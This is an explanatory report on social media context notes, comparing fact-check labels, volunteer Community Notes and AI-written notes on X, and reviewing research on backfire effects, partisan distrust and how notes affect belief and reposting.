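# Context notes written by AI: do they change beliefs, or make partisans distrust the annotator?

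## What is a context note, and who writes them now?

A context note is a short, sourced text under a social media post that corrects the post or adds information it left out. X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads show these notes to readers in the United States. Professional fact-checkers used to do most of this correcting. Since 2021 the platforms have shifted more of this work to volunteer users, and since September 2025 AI systems have also written notes on X.

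Whether a note works may depend on who readers think wrote it. In this report, "annotator" means whoever a reader takes to be the author, whether that is a fact-checking body, a crowd of users, an AI system or the company behind it. The reader's impression can be wrong. For example, on X, the company's own software drafts many notes, volunteers vote on them, and the result appears under the name Community Notes.

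### One rumour, four corrections

During the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press results page, taken while the agency was updating its California totals. Other accounts, including that of X's owner, Elon Musk, spread the shifting numbers as evidence that officials were rigging the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. In one version of the rumour, an update had contained no votes for Pratt. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, describes the episode in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. The claim was easy to check. The county registrar's data were public, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, who was from the same political camp as those spreading the rumour, reviewed the county's records and stated, "The claim is false. Each candidate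 received votes in every update."

The oldest way to correct such a post is the fact-check label, a brief warning that fact-checkers dispute it, usually with little explanation. Under Meta's old US programme, a Facebook user might have seen the Pratt screenshot with a line such as "False information, checked by independent fact-checkers", and could have clicked to read the reasons. According to PolitiFact's *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership*, fact-checkers picked the posts, did their own reporting and rated the posts' accuracy. Meta then showed posts rated misleading or false to fewer people, and notified users who had shared them.

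A user-written note puts the explanation on the post itself. On the Pratt rumour it might read "Los Angeles County's results show votes for every candidate, Pratt included, in every update", with a link to the registrar. On Meta's platforms a note can run to 500 characters, must link to a source and doesn't name its author, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page. Other volunteers then rate the note, and a scoring rule called the bridging algorithm lets it appear only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta promised in *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) that notes would not affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it. Meta's labels came with a reach penalty, which complicates any comparison of labels and notes outside experiments. If a labelled post spreads less, the ranking system may be the cause.

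An AI-written note looks much the same, but an automated account drafts it. Nathan Young, whose team built the writer of the first AI note to win approval, describes the steps in *World's First AI Community Note*. Users ask for a note on a post. The bot passes the post to a search model, which returns a summary with citations, and a second model drafts a note from that summary. The bot then opens the page the note cites and checks that the text supports the note, because language models tend to invent links. Finally, filters remove notes on jokes, notes on trivial points, and notes asserting that something did not happen. Young also instructed the model not to call posts false. For an August 2025 rumour that Donald Trump had died, the preferred note reported that Trump had been seen golfing on August 29, with a link. A similar note on the Pratt post would give the US attorney's finding and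 let the reader draw the conclusion.

These drafts can be wrong. In October 2025, an AI account proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it circulated and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). AI corrections also reach readers without going through raters when X users ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post whether it is true.

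The fourth form, the debunking dialogue, is a conversation of several turns in which an AI argues against a person's false belief. Someone convinced by the Pratt rumour might start with the screenshot, and the AI would answer that it shows a page in the middle of an update. The person might reply that county officials would deny fraud in any case. The AI could then bring up the US attorney, who had no obvious motive to protect the county. In a dialogue the AI can respond to the objections the person raises, whereas a note's writer has to guess which objection matters to the reader. But the person has to stop scrolling and agree to the conversation.

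Pratt's supporters and opponents saw none of this under the post on X. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that fact-checkers published quickly and that both human and AI writers proposed notes, but none of the notes passed the rating stage.

### How the platforms got here

Twitter, the company that became X, opened the first large programme of this kind in January 2021, as a US pilot called Birdwatch. It had first interviewed more than 100 users from across the political spectrum. According to Twitter's *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation*, they liked that the notes would be in the community's voice instead of the company's, and valued useful context more than a verdict of true or false. So the design was, from the start, partly a response to distrust of the annotator, since partisans may be readier to listen to notes the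 company didn't write. At first the notes appeared only on a separate website. Twitter renamed the system Community Notes in November 2022, soon after Musk bought the company, and YouTube added its own notes in 2024, according to Poynter (2025), a journalism institute.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, alleging bias. Fact-checkers disputed the allegation, citing their regular internal and external reviews for impartiality (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*). Meta began testing its own version of Community Notes that March. Presser (2025), TikTok's head of operations and trust and safety, announced on July 30 that nearly 80,000 US users had qualified to write its version, Footnotes, and unlike Meta, TikTok kept its professional fact-checking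 partners, according to The Star's *TikTok launches crowd-sourced debunking tool in US* (2025).

X admitted its first AI note writer on September 2, 2025. Academics and independent developers run some of these accounts, but in September 2026 six that X itself operates wrote 55% of all the notes shown to users, DiResta (2026) and two colleagues reported in *Briefing*. They argued that X had thereby taken back much of a power that Community Notes was supposed to give users. X's engineers Miller, Baxter and colleagues instead stress, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), that human ratings still decide which notes appear, and that purple text on the rating form and on a note's detail page identifies AI-written notes. Because X's own accounts write so many of the notes while human ratings decide which ones appear, it is hard to say who the annotator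 of an AI-written note is. A reader could reasonably name the crowd, the model or Musk's company, and might trust the three to very different degrees.

As of late 2026 Meta's programme runs in full only in the United States, where, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, it has 1.4 million contributors. In September Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries, where volunteers can write notes that the public does not yet see. Fact-checkers still label posts in those countries for now, but Meta intends to move away from fact-checking there once it is confident in the notes. The International Fact-Checking Network, which represents the profession, called notes alone inadequate, and the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, urged the company not to treat them as a direct replacement. Fact-checking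 also continues elsewhere. The news agency AFP alone checks posts for Meta in 26 languages, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

### What it means for a note to work

Researchers who report that corrections "work" may have measured any of five things.

The most direct measure of a note's effect is belief in the claim. Researchers show people a claim, such as the one about Pratt's missing votes, and ask how accurate it is, often on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 5 (certainly true). The effect is the difference in average ratings between people who saw the claim with the note and people who saw it without the note.

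Lower belief in false claims is good only if belief in true claims holds up, since a reader who learns to doubt everything will also doubt the falsehoods. Discernment accounts for this by subtracting average belief in false posts from average belief in true ones. To measure a change in discernment, a group of readers could rate a mix of posts before and after seeing corrections.

| | Belief in true posts | Belief in false posts | Discernment |
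| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| After | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| After, if doubt spreads evenly | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

In the second row, readers believed all the posts less than they had, but belief in false posts fell by 0.4 and belief in true posts by only 0.2, so discernment rose by 0.2. In the third row, belief in false posts also fell by 0.4, so a study that tested only false posts would report the same success. But these readers became more suspicious of true and false posts alike, and were no better at telling them apart.

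Discernment gives true and false posts equal weight, though a real feed may contain far more of one than the other. In a feed of 95 true posts and 5 false ones, the changes in the second row add up to 19 points of belief lost on true posts (95 × 0.2) and 2 points on false ones (5 × 0.4). Discernment has improved, but most of the lost belief is in true posts. How worrying this is depends on whether a note makes people doubt only the post it is attached to or the posts around it too.

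Willingness to share a post is separate from believing it. Researchers measure it in surveys by asking whether people would pass a post on, and on live platforms by counting reposts. A partisan may share the Pratt rumour without being sure of it, because it flatters their side, and may stop once a note makes sharing it embarrassing, without changing their mind about the count. This distinction is easy to lose in summaries. The effects of Community Notes that Miller and colleagues list include a 46% drop in reposts once a note is attached, from Slaughter and colleagues, and a 103% rise in the odds that users delete a misleading post, from Chuai and colleagues. Those are real effects on what circulates, but neither figure measures whether anyone who read a note came to believe something different.

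Trust in the annotator is an opinion about the source, which researchers usually measure by asking people how reliable, honest or fair they think it is. A related measure is perceived slant, or how far left or right people think the annotator leans. Someone can accept a particular correction from an annotator they distrust, just as they can believe the football results in a newspaper they dislike.

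Helpfulness ratings come from the volunteers who vote on proposed notes, and they determine whether a note appears on X or on Meta's platforms. They are the measure most easily mistaken for evidence that a note corrected a false belief. Raters have signed up to judge notes, so they may differ a good deal from the people who believed a rumour. A rater who already knew that the Pratt claim was false can find a note on it very helpful without learning anything from it. A note can also win approval without correcting anything. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta's raters had found helpful in the month before the 2026 midterm elections, and concluded that many offered unnecessary context or opinion. In the Pratt case, by contrast, accurate corrections existed but raters did not agree to show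 any of them. The difference between approval and correction matters even more for AI writers, because X trained its own on data about which notes people found helpful. Its record of approved notes is good evidence that it has learned what raters like.

### Two questions about distrust

Worries about partisan annotators run together two claims in which trust plays opposite roles.

The first possibility is that distrust weakens the correction. A conservative who thinks fact-checkers are Democrats sees the label on the Pratt post and discounts it. The cleanest test keeps the words of a note fixed and changes only the name on it, so that some readers think a fact-checking organisation wrote it and others an AI system. Comparing people who already trust fact-checkers with people who don't is easier, but the result is harder to interpret, since the distrustful may also have been more attached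 to the rumour to begin with. Augenstein and colleagues cite studies in which expert labels reduced belief in misinformation "even among skeptics". These studies show that distrust doesn't cancel a correction entirely, but not whether sceptics change their beliefs as much as everybody else.

The second claim is that corrections cause the distrust, so trust is the outcome to measure. To test this, researchers show some people corrections of their own side's posts, show others no corrections, and then ask everyone how much they trust the annotator.

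Either claim can be true without the other. One Pratt supporter might dismiss the note because they decided years ago that fact-checkers are biased, and trust them no less afterwards because that trust was already as low as it could be. Another might accept that every update contained votes for Pratt but still conclude that the annotator only checks conservatives. A study that measured only beliefs about the vote count, straight after the note, would record the second reader as a success and miss the distrust, which would show up only when the next note appeared.

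## Do corrections change partisans' beliefs, or do they backfire?

When human fact-checkers correct a false claim, partisans usually end up closer to the truth, even if their own side made the claim. For much of the 2010s many people believed the opposite, largely because one paper reported that corrections had made conservatives believe false claims more strongly, which researchers call the backfire effect. Researchers later looked for this effect in experiments with far more participants and almost never found it. They did find that corrections work better on some readers than others, that the effects often fade, and that people who accept a corrected fact may not change their politics.

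Backfire is different from resistance. Suppose fact-checkers label the Pratt post, and the label lowers average belief in it among Pratt's opponents by 0.6 on a five-point scale. If it lowers belief among his supporters by only 0.2, they have resisted the correction but still moved closer to the truth. If it raises their belief by 0.2, it has backfired. The gap between the two camps widens in both cases, so a study that measured only the gap couldn't distinguish resistance from backfire. The difference matters to platforms because a label that partisans merely resist is still worth showing to them.

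### The experiments that reported backfire

In one experiment in *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article in fall 2005. It covered a campaign speech in which George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no weapons stockpiles and no active weapons programme just before the invasion. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (WMD), but that Saddam "was able to hide or destroy these weapons right before U.S. forces arrived".

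In spring 2006, another 197 students read three more articles. One was a simpler version of the WMD story. Another quoted Bush's claim that his tax cuts had helped increase government revenue, with a correction that revenue had fallen sharply after the 2001 cuts and in 2004 was still below its 2000 level. The last tested a belief more common on the left, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only restricted federal funding for it.

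Two of the four corrections backfired among conservatives:

| False claim | Students | Agreed, without correction | Agreed, with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq had WMD (2005) | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

The stem cell correction lowered belief among conservatives and centrists but produced no detectable change among liberals. The liberals' resistance was therefore stronger than the resistance in the Pratt example.

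Nyhan and Reifler's explanation was that a reader who meets an unwelcome fact searches their memory for objections to it, and may end up with more arguments for their original view in mind than they had at the start. They doubted that distrust of the news source could explain the backfire, since a reader who distrusts a source can ignore the correction, which would leave their belief unchanged. In 2006 they also showed students the same articles under the name of either the New York Times or FoxNews.com, and this made no significant difference. They conceded that the change of name may have been too subtle for students to notice.

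### Why the result did not generalise

The 2005 experiment included only 33 conservatives. If they split about evenly between the two versions of the article, the jump from 32% to 64% amounts to about five students, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 65 percentage points. Nyhan and Reifler's main analysis was more sensitive because it used all the students and the full rating scales, and there the effect was statistically significant. But an estimate this imprecise could easily be far too large. The tax-cut result is based on more people and is somewhat more reliable.

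The wording of the 2005 statement probably mattered too. It combined the claim that Iraq had weapons with an excuse for why nobody had found them, and a conservative who had just read that there were no stockpiles could take the excuse as the natural reply. With the simpler 2006 wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler listed several possible reasons for the reversal, including the wording, the Bush administration's move away from WMD as the reason for the war, and conservatives caring less about Iraq than they had the previous fall. Among students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, the correction had no effect on conservatives, but only eight of those students were right of centre.

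The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then repeated the design on a much larger scale. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* they showed more than 10,000 people misleading statements by politicians of both parties, on 52 topics across five experiments, and gave some of them corrections. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), the corrections moved beliefs significantly toward the facts on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. No topic produced a reliable backfire. In an early round of 36 topics one had, and it was again Iraqi WMD, but Poynter (2016) reported that a simpler phrasing made even that one go away. Nyhan and Reifler took the news well, and ended up working with Wood and Porter on a joint project, as Collins recounts in *Is there a “backfire effect”?*

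Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, asked a broader question: does evidence against people's political opinions push them the other way? They ran three experiments:

- Soon after the June 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs from an invented study suggesting that gun control works, or that it doesn't, or saw nothing.
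- 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage.
- 686 people read pairs of invented research reports on whether the death penalty deters crime. This adapted a famous 1979 experiment in which students on both sides came away from mixed evidence reporting stronger views than before.

(The participant counts for the last two experiments are those given in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a list of small corrections that leave the conclusions alone.)

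Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects, separately for people who started on different sides of each issue. Of these, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. For example, supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against it wanted a wage $1.70 an hour lower than supporters who watched one video on each side.

Guess and Coppock were careful to note that a group's average can hide backfire in some of its members. A person backfires if evidence against a claim leaves them believing it more than they would have without the evidence. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the evidence, so researchers can only compare groups. If a group's average moves the wrong way, some of its members must have backfired. If it moves the right way, a few might still have backfired but been outweighed by the rest. One partial check is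 whether answers became more spread out, as they would if people were moving in opposite directions. The spread didn't grow in the gun control experiment, and the death penalty experiment gave no good evidence of growth either. The spread did grow among some people who watched one minimum-wage video from each side, but that could also happen if everybody moved the right way and some moved further than others.

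Comparing each person's ratings before and after a correction seems to avoid this problem but introduces another, because people don't give exactly the same answer twice. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by one point on a ten-point scale, and random variation in the difference between their two ratings has a standard deviation of two points. Then about 31% of people will give a higher rating after the correction, even though it lowered everyone's belief.

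Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested whether this kind of noise explains reports of backfire. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims, then rated them again three weeks later. One group read a correction after each first rating, while a control group read none, which showed how much answers drift on their own. No claim backfired more among people who had read corrections than among people who hadn't. Claims that people rated less consistently seemed to backfire more often, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate. Backfire rates showed no such relationship with how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they had believed it, although the theory of defensive partisans predicts that they should.

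An earlier review of 31 studies, by three of the same researchers, found that 81% of reported backfires were measured with a single question, which is usually less reliable than several questions combined. The reports of partisan backfire all came from subgroups, which differed from one study to the next. If researchers look at enough small groups with noisy measures, some groups will move the wrong way by chance. This, together with the peculiar wording of the 2005 statement, seems the best explanation of why the 2010 result didn't generalise.

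The noise problem also affects a newer claim, that backfire depends on who does the correcting. In a preprint described by Nieman Lab (2023), Reinero and colleagues showed 1,217 people misleading tweets followed by tweets correcting them. About half of the responses moved toward the truth, a quarter didn't change, and a quarter moved further into the false belief. Corrections from the other party were 52% more likely to "backfire" in this sense. But suppose that, in the example above, a correction from the other party lowered everybody's belief by half a point instead of a full point. The share of people who seem to have moved the wrong way would rise from 31% to 40%, so backfire would look about 30% more likely even though nobody's belief had grown stronger. Weaker corrections from the other party would therefore produce at least part of what Reinero and colleagues saw. Distinguishing this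 from real backfire would take a group that rates the tweets twice with no correction in between.

Some people's beliefs also become less accurate after a correction when American party politics isn't involved. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* studied young people in China and found that, on one false story, 41.4% became more accurate, 44.5% didn't change and 14.1% became less accurate, mostly by going from being unsure to believing the story.

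Corrections may still backfire in narrow circumstances. One experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* gave people a correction of a claim they had not seen before, and made some of them sceptical of the correction's source. In open-ended answers, the sceptical group relied on the false claim more than people who had seen no correction. One participant reasoned that if "they" were denying that a sports arena had caused a government deficit, then it probably had. But the same group showed no backfire on rating scales. Notes from an annotator that readers distrust might backfire in the same way, especially when readers first hear of the rumour from the note.

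Some researchers also worried that repeating a myth to correct it makes it more familiar, and so more believable. For years the standard advice to journalists was to repeat false claims as little as possible. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration of this effect to an unpublished experiment with a flyer of myths and facts about the flu vaccine. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a later, failed attempt to reproduce a similar result with more reliable measures. So a note can safely state the claim it is correcting.

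### Fact-check labels and readers who distrust fact-checkers

The best evidence on labels comes from Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*. They first surveyed 1,000 people to validate a measure of trust in fact-checkers, then pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in total. Participants saw a mix of true and false news posts and either judged their accuracy or said whether they would share them. A randomly chosen group saw warning labels from fact-checkers on a high proportion of the false posts, and the rest saw none.

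| | Fall in belief in false posts | Fall in sharing of false posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Those who most distrust fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If 30 in 100 readers would believe a false headline without a label, a 27.6% reduction leaves about 22 who believe it, and a 12.9% reduction leaves about 26. So people who distrust fact-checkers show mild resistance to the labels but no sign of backfire. Their belief still falls, but only about half as much as the average.

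The effect on sharing shrinks less among people who distrust fact-checkers, to about two-thirds of the average. One plausible reason is that sharing is public, so a label can embarrass even people who think it is wrong. Another is that some people who say they distrust fact-checkers are repeating their party's politicians, and take more notice of labels than their answers suggest.

Because Martel and Rand measured trust but didn't change it, their results don't show that distrust itself weakens the labels. People who distrust fact-checkers also lean right, and the research on party is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that most studies find little or no effect of ideology on whether corrections work. It also cites survey experiments in which labels from Facebook and pre-Musk Twitter had less effect on Republicans.

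The experiments tested labels under favourable conditions. Participants saw the label and answered in the same sitting, and they reported what they would share but didn't actually share anything. Most importantly, the researchers labelled most of the false posts, which no platform has managed to do.

### What a correction leaves unchanged

By 2021 Nyhan had concluded that backfire was not the reason false political beliefs last. He argued that corrections usually help the people who receive them, but that the gains often fade or are drowned out by politicians and media that repeat the false claim. In *Uncertain podcast on backfire effect persistence* (2024), he directs listeners to his article on this, "Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions".

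Corrections also affect belief much less than party does. In the experiment by Reinero and colleagues with the most famous politicians, such as Barack Obama and Donald Trump, a correction lowered belief in the misleading tweet by an average of only 3.7 points out of 100, compared with 9.3 points for little-known party figures and 5.9 for ordinary Twitter users. Whether the misleading tweet came from the reader's own party or the other one mattered about five times as much as the correction, and about twelve times as much with the famous politicians. The comparison is a little unfair to the corrections, since people formed their views of Trump or Obama over years and the correction was one tweet, but corrections in a political feed face the same long-held views.

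Earlier studies often find that the effect of a fact-check fades within days or weeks, according to *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a 2026 study of fact-checks about the Olympics. But Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that people who had read corrections still believed the false claims much less than a control group did three weeks later. Their corrections were more like context notes than labels, at about 60 words each with a short explanation and a reference to a reputable source. Participants also had to say how surprising they found each correction, which required them to pay attention to it, while someone scrolling past a note may not. And many of the claims were not partisan (one was that the British spread Marmite contains meat), so participants were unlikely to hear them repeated in the following weeks.

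Researchers don't fully understand why corrections fade, and forgetting may not be the explanation. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, a set of four studies, people who remembered more of a fact-checking article rejected the rumour more firmly. However, giving some readers a memory test straight after the article helped them remember more of it a week later without making them more likely to reject the rumour. So the people who remembered the article well may simply have been readier to believe it. If so, making a note more memorable wouldn't make its effect last longer.

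Correcting a factual belief often doesn't change the opinion that went with it. In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, people who read two reports that the death penalty deters crime believed in deterrence about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two reports that it doesn't. This was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. The difference in support for the death penalty itself was smaller, at 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. This isn't irrational, because someone who thinks the state should never kill has no reason to change their mind over a crime statistic.

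Older studies that Nyhan and Reifler reviewed had mixed results on whether facts change opinions. In one, giving Illinois residents facts about welfare did not change their views of welfare policy. In another, correcting people's overestimates of the number of immigrants in the United States did little to change their attitudes toward immigration. But some blunter presentations of facts, on welfare and on crime, did shift opinions. In a 2020 study by Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood, correcting Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but did not change how they felt about him.

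So notes probably won't change votes, but that may make partisans more willing to accept them. A Pratt supporter can agree that every update contained votes for Pratt without giving up anything they care about, as long as the note is limited to that fact.

### Effects on posts that nobody corrected, or corrected wrongly

Corrections can also change what people believe about true posts, and about false posts that have no label.

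Readers trust a true post less when fact-checkers wrongly label it, which researchers call the tainted truth effect. A label can work even when it is wrong, because most readers rely on the verdict without looking into the reasons. He and colleagues found that wrong AI verdicts sway people too. The mistaken AI note about the Boston protest video could have done this kind of damage if raters had approved it, and screenshots of the note may have done some anyway.

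General warnings can lower belief in true posts even when the warnings are accurate. A banner that tells readers to beware of false news doesn't identify the false posts. In a 2020 experiment that compared such warnings with labels on particular headlines, Katherine Clayton and colleagues found that a general warning also lowered belief in true headlines. A note has an advantage over a general warning because it addresses one post and gives the reader something specific to check.

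In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues described the opposite problem, the implied truth effect, in which readers take a missing label as a sign that fact-checkers have approved the post. In a passage quoted in *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, they call the missing warning "ambiguous", since it may mean that nobody has checked the headline, or that somebody has checked it and found it true. If readers assume that somebody has checked it, labelling some false posts makes the unlabelled ones more believable.

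When fact-checkers label some false posts, it is reasonable for readers to trust unlabelled posts a little more. If 30% of the posts in a feed are false, and fact-checkers label half of those and no true posts, only about 18% of the unlabelled posts are false. But the extra trust also goes to the false posts that fact-checkers missed. If they label only one false post in twenty, about 29% of the unlabelled posts are false, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a post is true. The harm is greatest when readers overestimate how much fact-checkers cover.

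Whether labels help on balance then depends on what share of false posts get one. Suppose, for illustration, that a label lowers belief in a false post by 0.4 points and raises belief in each unlabelled false post by 0.1. Labels then lower total belief in false posts only if fact-checkers label more than one in five (the break-even point, where 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 0.8). The real figures may be quite different, but the same trade-off means that results from experiments that label most false posts may not carry over to a platform where most false posts, like the Pratt screenshot on X, never get a visible correction.

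One remedy is to mark true headlines as verified, so that readers don't take a missing label as approval. *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* reports that this counters the effect. But it would require checking many true posts that nobody has complained about, and human fact-checkers already struggle to keep up with the false ones.

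## Do notes written by users work better than labels from fact-checkers?

The evidence so far suggests that notes written by users work somewhat better than labels from fact-checkers. Readers trust a user-written note a little more than a bare fact-check label, mainly because the note explains what is wrong with the post. On X, people also repost a misleading post far less once a note appears under it. But the note usually appears after most of the reposts have happened, and a fall in reposts doesn't show that anyone stopped believing the post.

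Notes might work better than labels because many people distrust fact-checkers. In surveys, 70% of Republicans and half of all American adults think fact-checkers are biased. These readers may trust ordinary users more than professionals, or they may find an explanation more convincing than a verdict. Replacing a label with a note changes both the author and the format, so a simple comparison of the two can't show which change matters.

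### The source or the explanation?

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, tried to separate the two. In spring 2023 they recruited 1,810 Americans online, 52% of whom preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and showed all of them the same 36 real posts from X with the authors' names removed. Half of the posts were misleading and half were not. Each half contained equal numbers of posts that suited Republicans, Democrats and neither party. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of four groups:

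- The control group saw the posts with no corrections.
- A second group saw a label on every misleading post saying that expert fact-checkers had judged it misleading.
- A third group saw the same kind of label, but attributed to community fact-checkers.
- The last group saw the actual note from X under every misleading post. Raters on X had already found all these notes helpful.

Everyone rated how misleading each post was, and the groups that saw corrections also rated how trustworthy each correction was. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

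| | Expert label | Community label | Community note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust in the correction | 59 | 57 | 63 |
| Misleading posts seemed more misleading by | 7.1 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Accurate posts seemed less misleading by | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Average improvement over both kinds of post | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

The last three rows compare each group with the control group. Participants trusted the community label slightly less than the expert label, so attributing a verdict to the community did not make it more credible. They trusted the note more than either label, which suggests that its explanation increased trust.

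No group saw an explanation attributed to experts, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the same text as much, or more, if it had been attributed to a fact-checker.

Replacing an expert label with a note raised trust by 4.5 to 7.4 points among Biden supporters and by 2.3 to 4.2 points among Trump supporters, depending on which side the post favoured. Notes did not close the gap between the parties, as average trust in them was 68 among Biden supporters and 58 among Trump supporters.

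Trust rose least, by 2.3 points, when Trump supporters read notes on misleading posts that favoured their own side. Yet they rated those posts 4.5 points more misleading with a note than with an expert label, compared with 2.4 points for Biden supporters rating pro-Democratic posts. Trump supporters seem to have absorbed the information while staying wary of the people who supplied it. On posts that favoured the other side, notes did no better than expert labels for either group, probably because partisans were already ready to disbelieve those posts.

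The figures for accurate posts reflect the implied truth effect, in which people trust uncorrected posts more when other posts carry corrections. In the survey this extra trust was justified, because the researchers had corrected every misleading post, and it raised the expert labels' overall score enough to make them statistically indistinguishable from notes. Notes produced less of this trust than labels did, so they may have a bigger advantage than in the survey on X, where some of it would go to false posts.

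Drolsbach and colleagues ran a follow-up with 675 people to test whether a note works better with an explicit statement that community fact-checkers judged the post misleading. On average the statement made no difference to trust, but trust rose by 2.5 points among Trump supporters and fell by 2.6 among Biden supporters. This doesn't fit the common assumption that conservatives want context without a verdict. The statement also made misleading posts seem 2 points more misleading than the note alone did.

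The researchers combined the two experiments to estimate how much an explanation adds to trust when both versions carry the same community label. The explanation raised trust by 5.4 points overall, 6.7 among Trump supporters and 3.5 among Biden supporters. This estimate is less certain than the others because it adds up results from separate groups of participants.

All these effects are modest, and the conditions favoured notes. Raters on X who usually disagree had already approved the notes, and participants had to look at each one. The sample came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and probably overrepresented highly educated people.

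Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, tested something close to the missing comparison between an explanation from users and one from experts. They showed 102 X users from Australia, Britain and the United States four false and two true posts about homelessness, a topic they chose because it isn't very politically charged. Participants rated how likely each post was to be true, read either a mock Community Note or a mock post from Reuters' fact-checking account, then rated the original post again.

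Average belief in the false posts fell from 55.0 to 47.4 out of 100 among people who read notes, and from 55.4 to 49.2 among people who read the Reuters fact-checks. Vu and Saling conclude that the crowd is as effective as the experts, but 102 people are too few to establish that. Their test statistics imply that the notes could be anywhere from about 4 points worse to 7 points better than the fact-checks. The study also had no group that rated the posts twice without a correction, so some of the fall may reflect participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, the result fits Drolsbach and colleagues' finding. When both corrections include an explanation, the source seems to matter little, at least on a subject that doesn't divide the parties.

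### What happens to reposts on X

The survey experiments guaranteed that people saw the corrections. To measure the effect of notes on a live platform, researchers would ideally show them to a random half of users. Twitter could run such tests itself, and *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) cites one study on the platform in which notes reduced reposts by up to 34%. Outside researchers have to estimate what would have happened to a post without its note, and their results depend on the method they use.

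*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), is the largest study. They collected 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 on which users had proposed notes, and tracked how many reposts each gained over its first 36 hours. They paired each post that had a shown note with a similar post whose note never appeared, matching on traits such as the author's followers and the post's topic and tone. Then they compared how reposting changed in the two groups when the note appeared (difference-in-differences).

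Suppose a post is getting 100 reposts an hour before its note appears and 20 an hour afterwards. Reposts slow down over time anyway, so the note didn't cause the whole fall. If the matched post without a note fell from 100 to 50 over the same period, we would expect the noted post to have fallen to about 50 without its note. The note's effect is therefore the fall from 50 to 20, or 60%.

Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut subsequent reposts by 61.2% on average, with the reduction rising from 36% in the first hour to 67% in the twelfth. The effect was weaker for political posts and posts by influential accounts, but still large. Slaughter and colleagues used a different method and estimated a 46% fall in reposts from a set of 40,074 posts. They compared each noted post with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other posts used to estimate how the post would have spread without the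 note.

Posts with shown notes may differ from the rest in ways that matching doesn't account for. Raters who usually disagree had agreed about those notes, so the posts may have been more blatantly false, and blatant falsehoods may stop spreading sooner. The two groups followed similar trends in the hours before the notes appeared, which makes this worry less serious but doesn't rule out a difference that emerged only later.

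### Why an earlier study found no effect

Some of the same researchers had previously reported that Community Notes made no detectable difference. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studied the October 2022 launch, when approved notes, previously visible only to pilot participants, became visible to everyone in the United States. If notes reduce sharing, retweets of posts with approved notes should then have fallen relative to retweets of posts whose notes raters had not approved.

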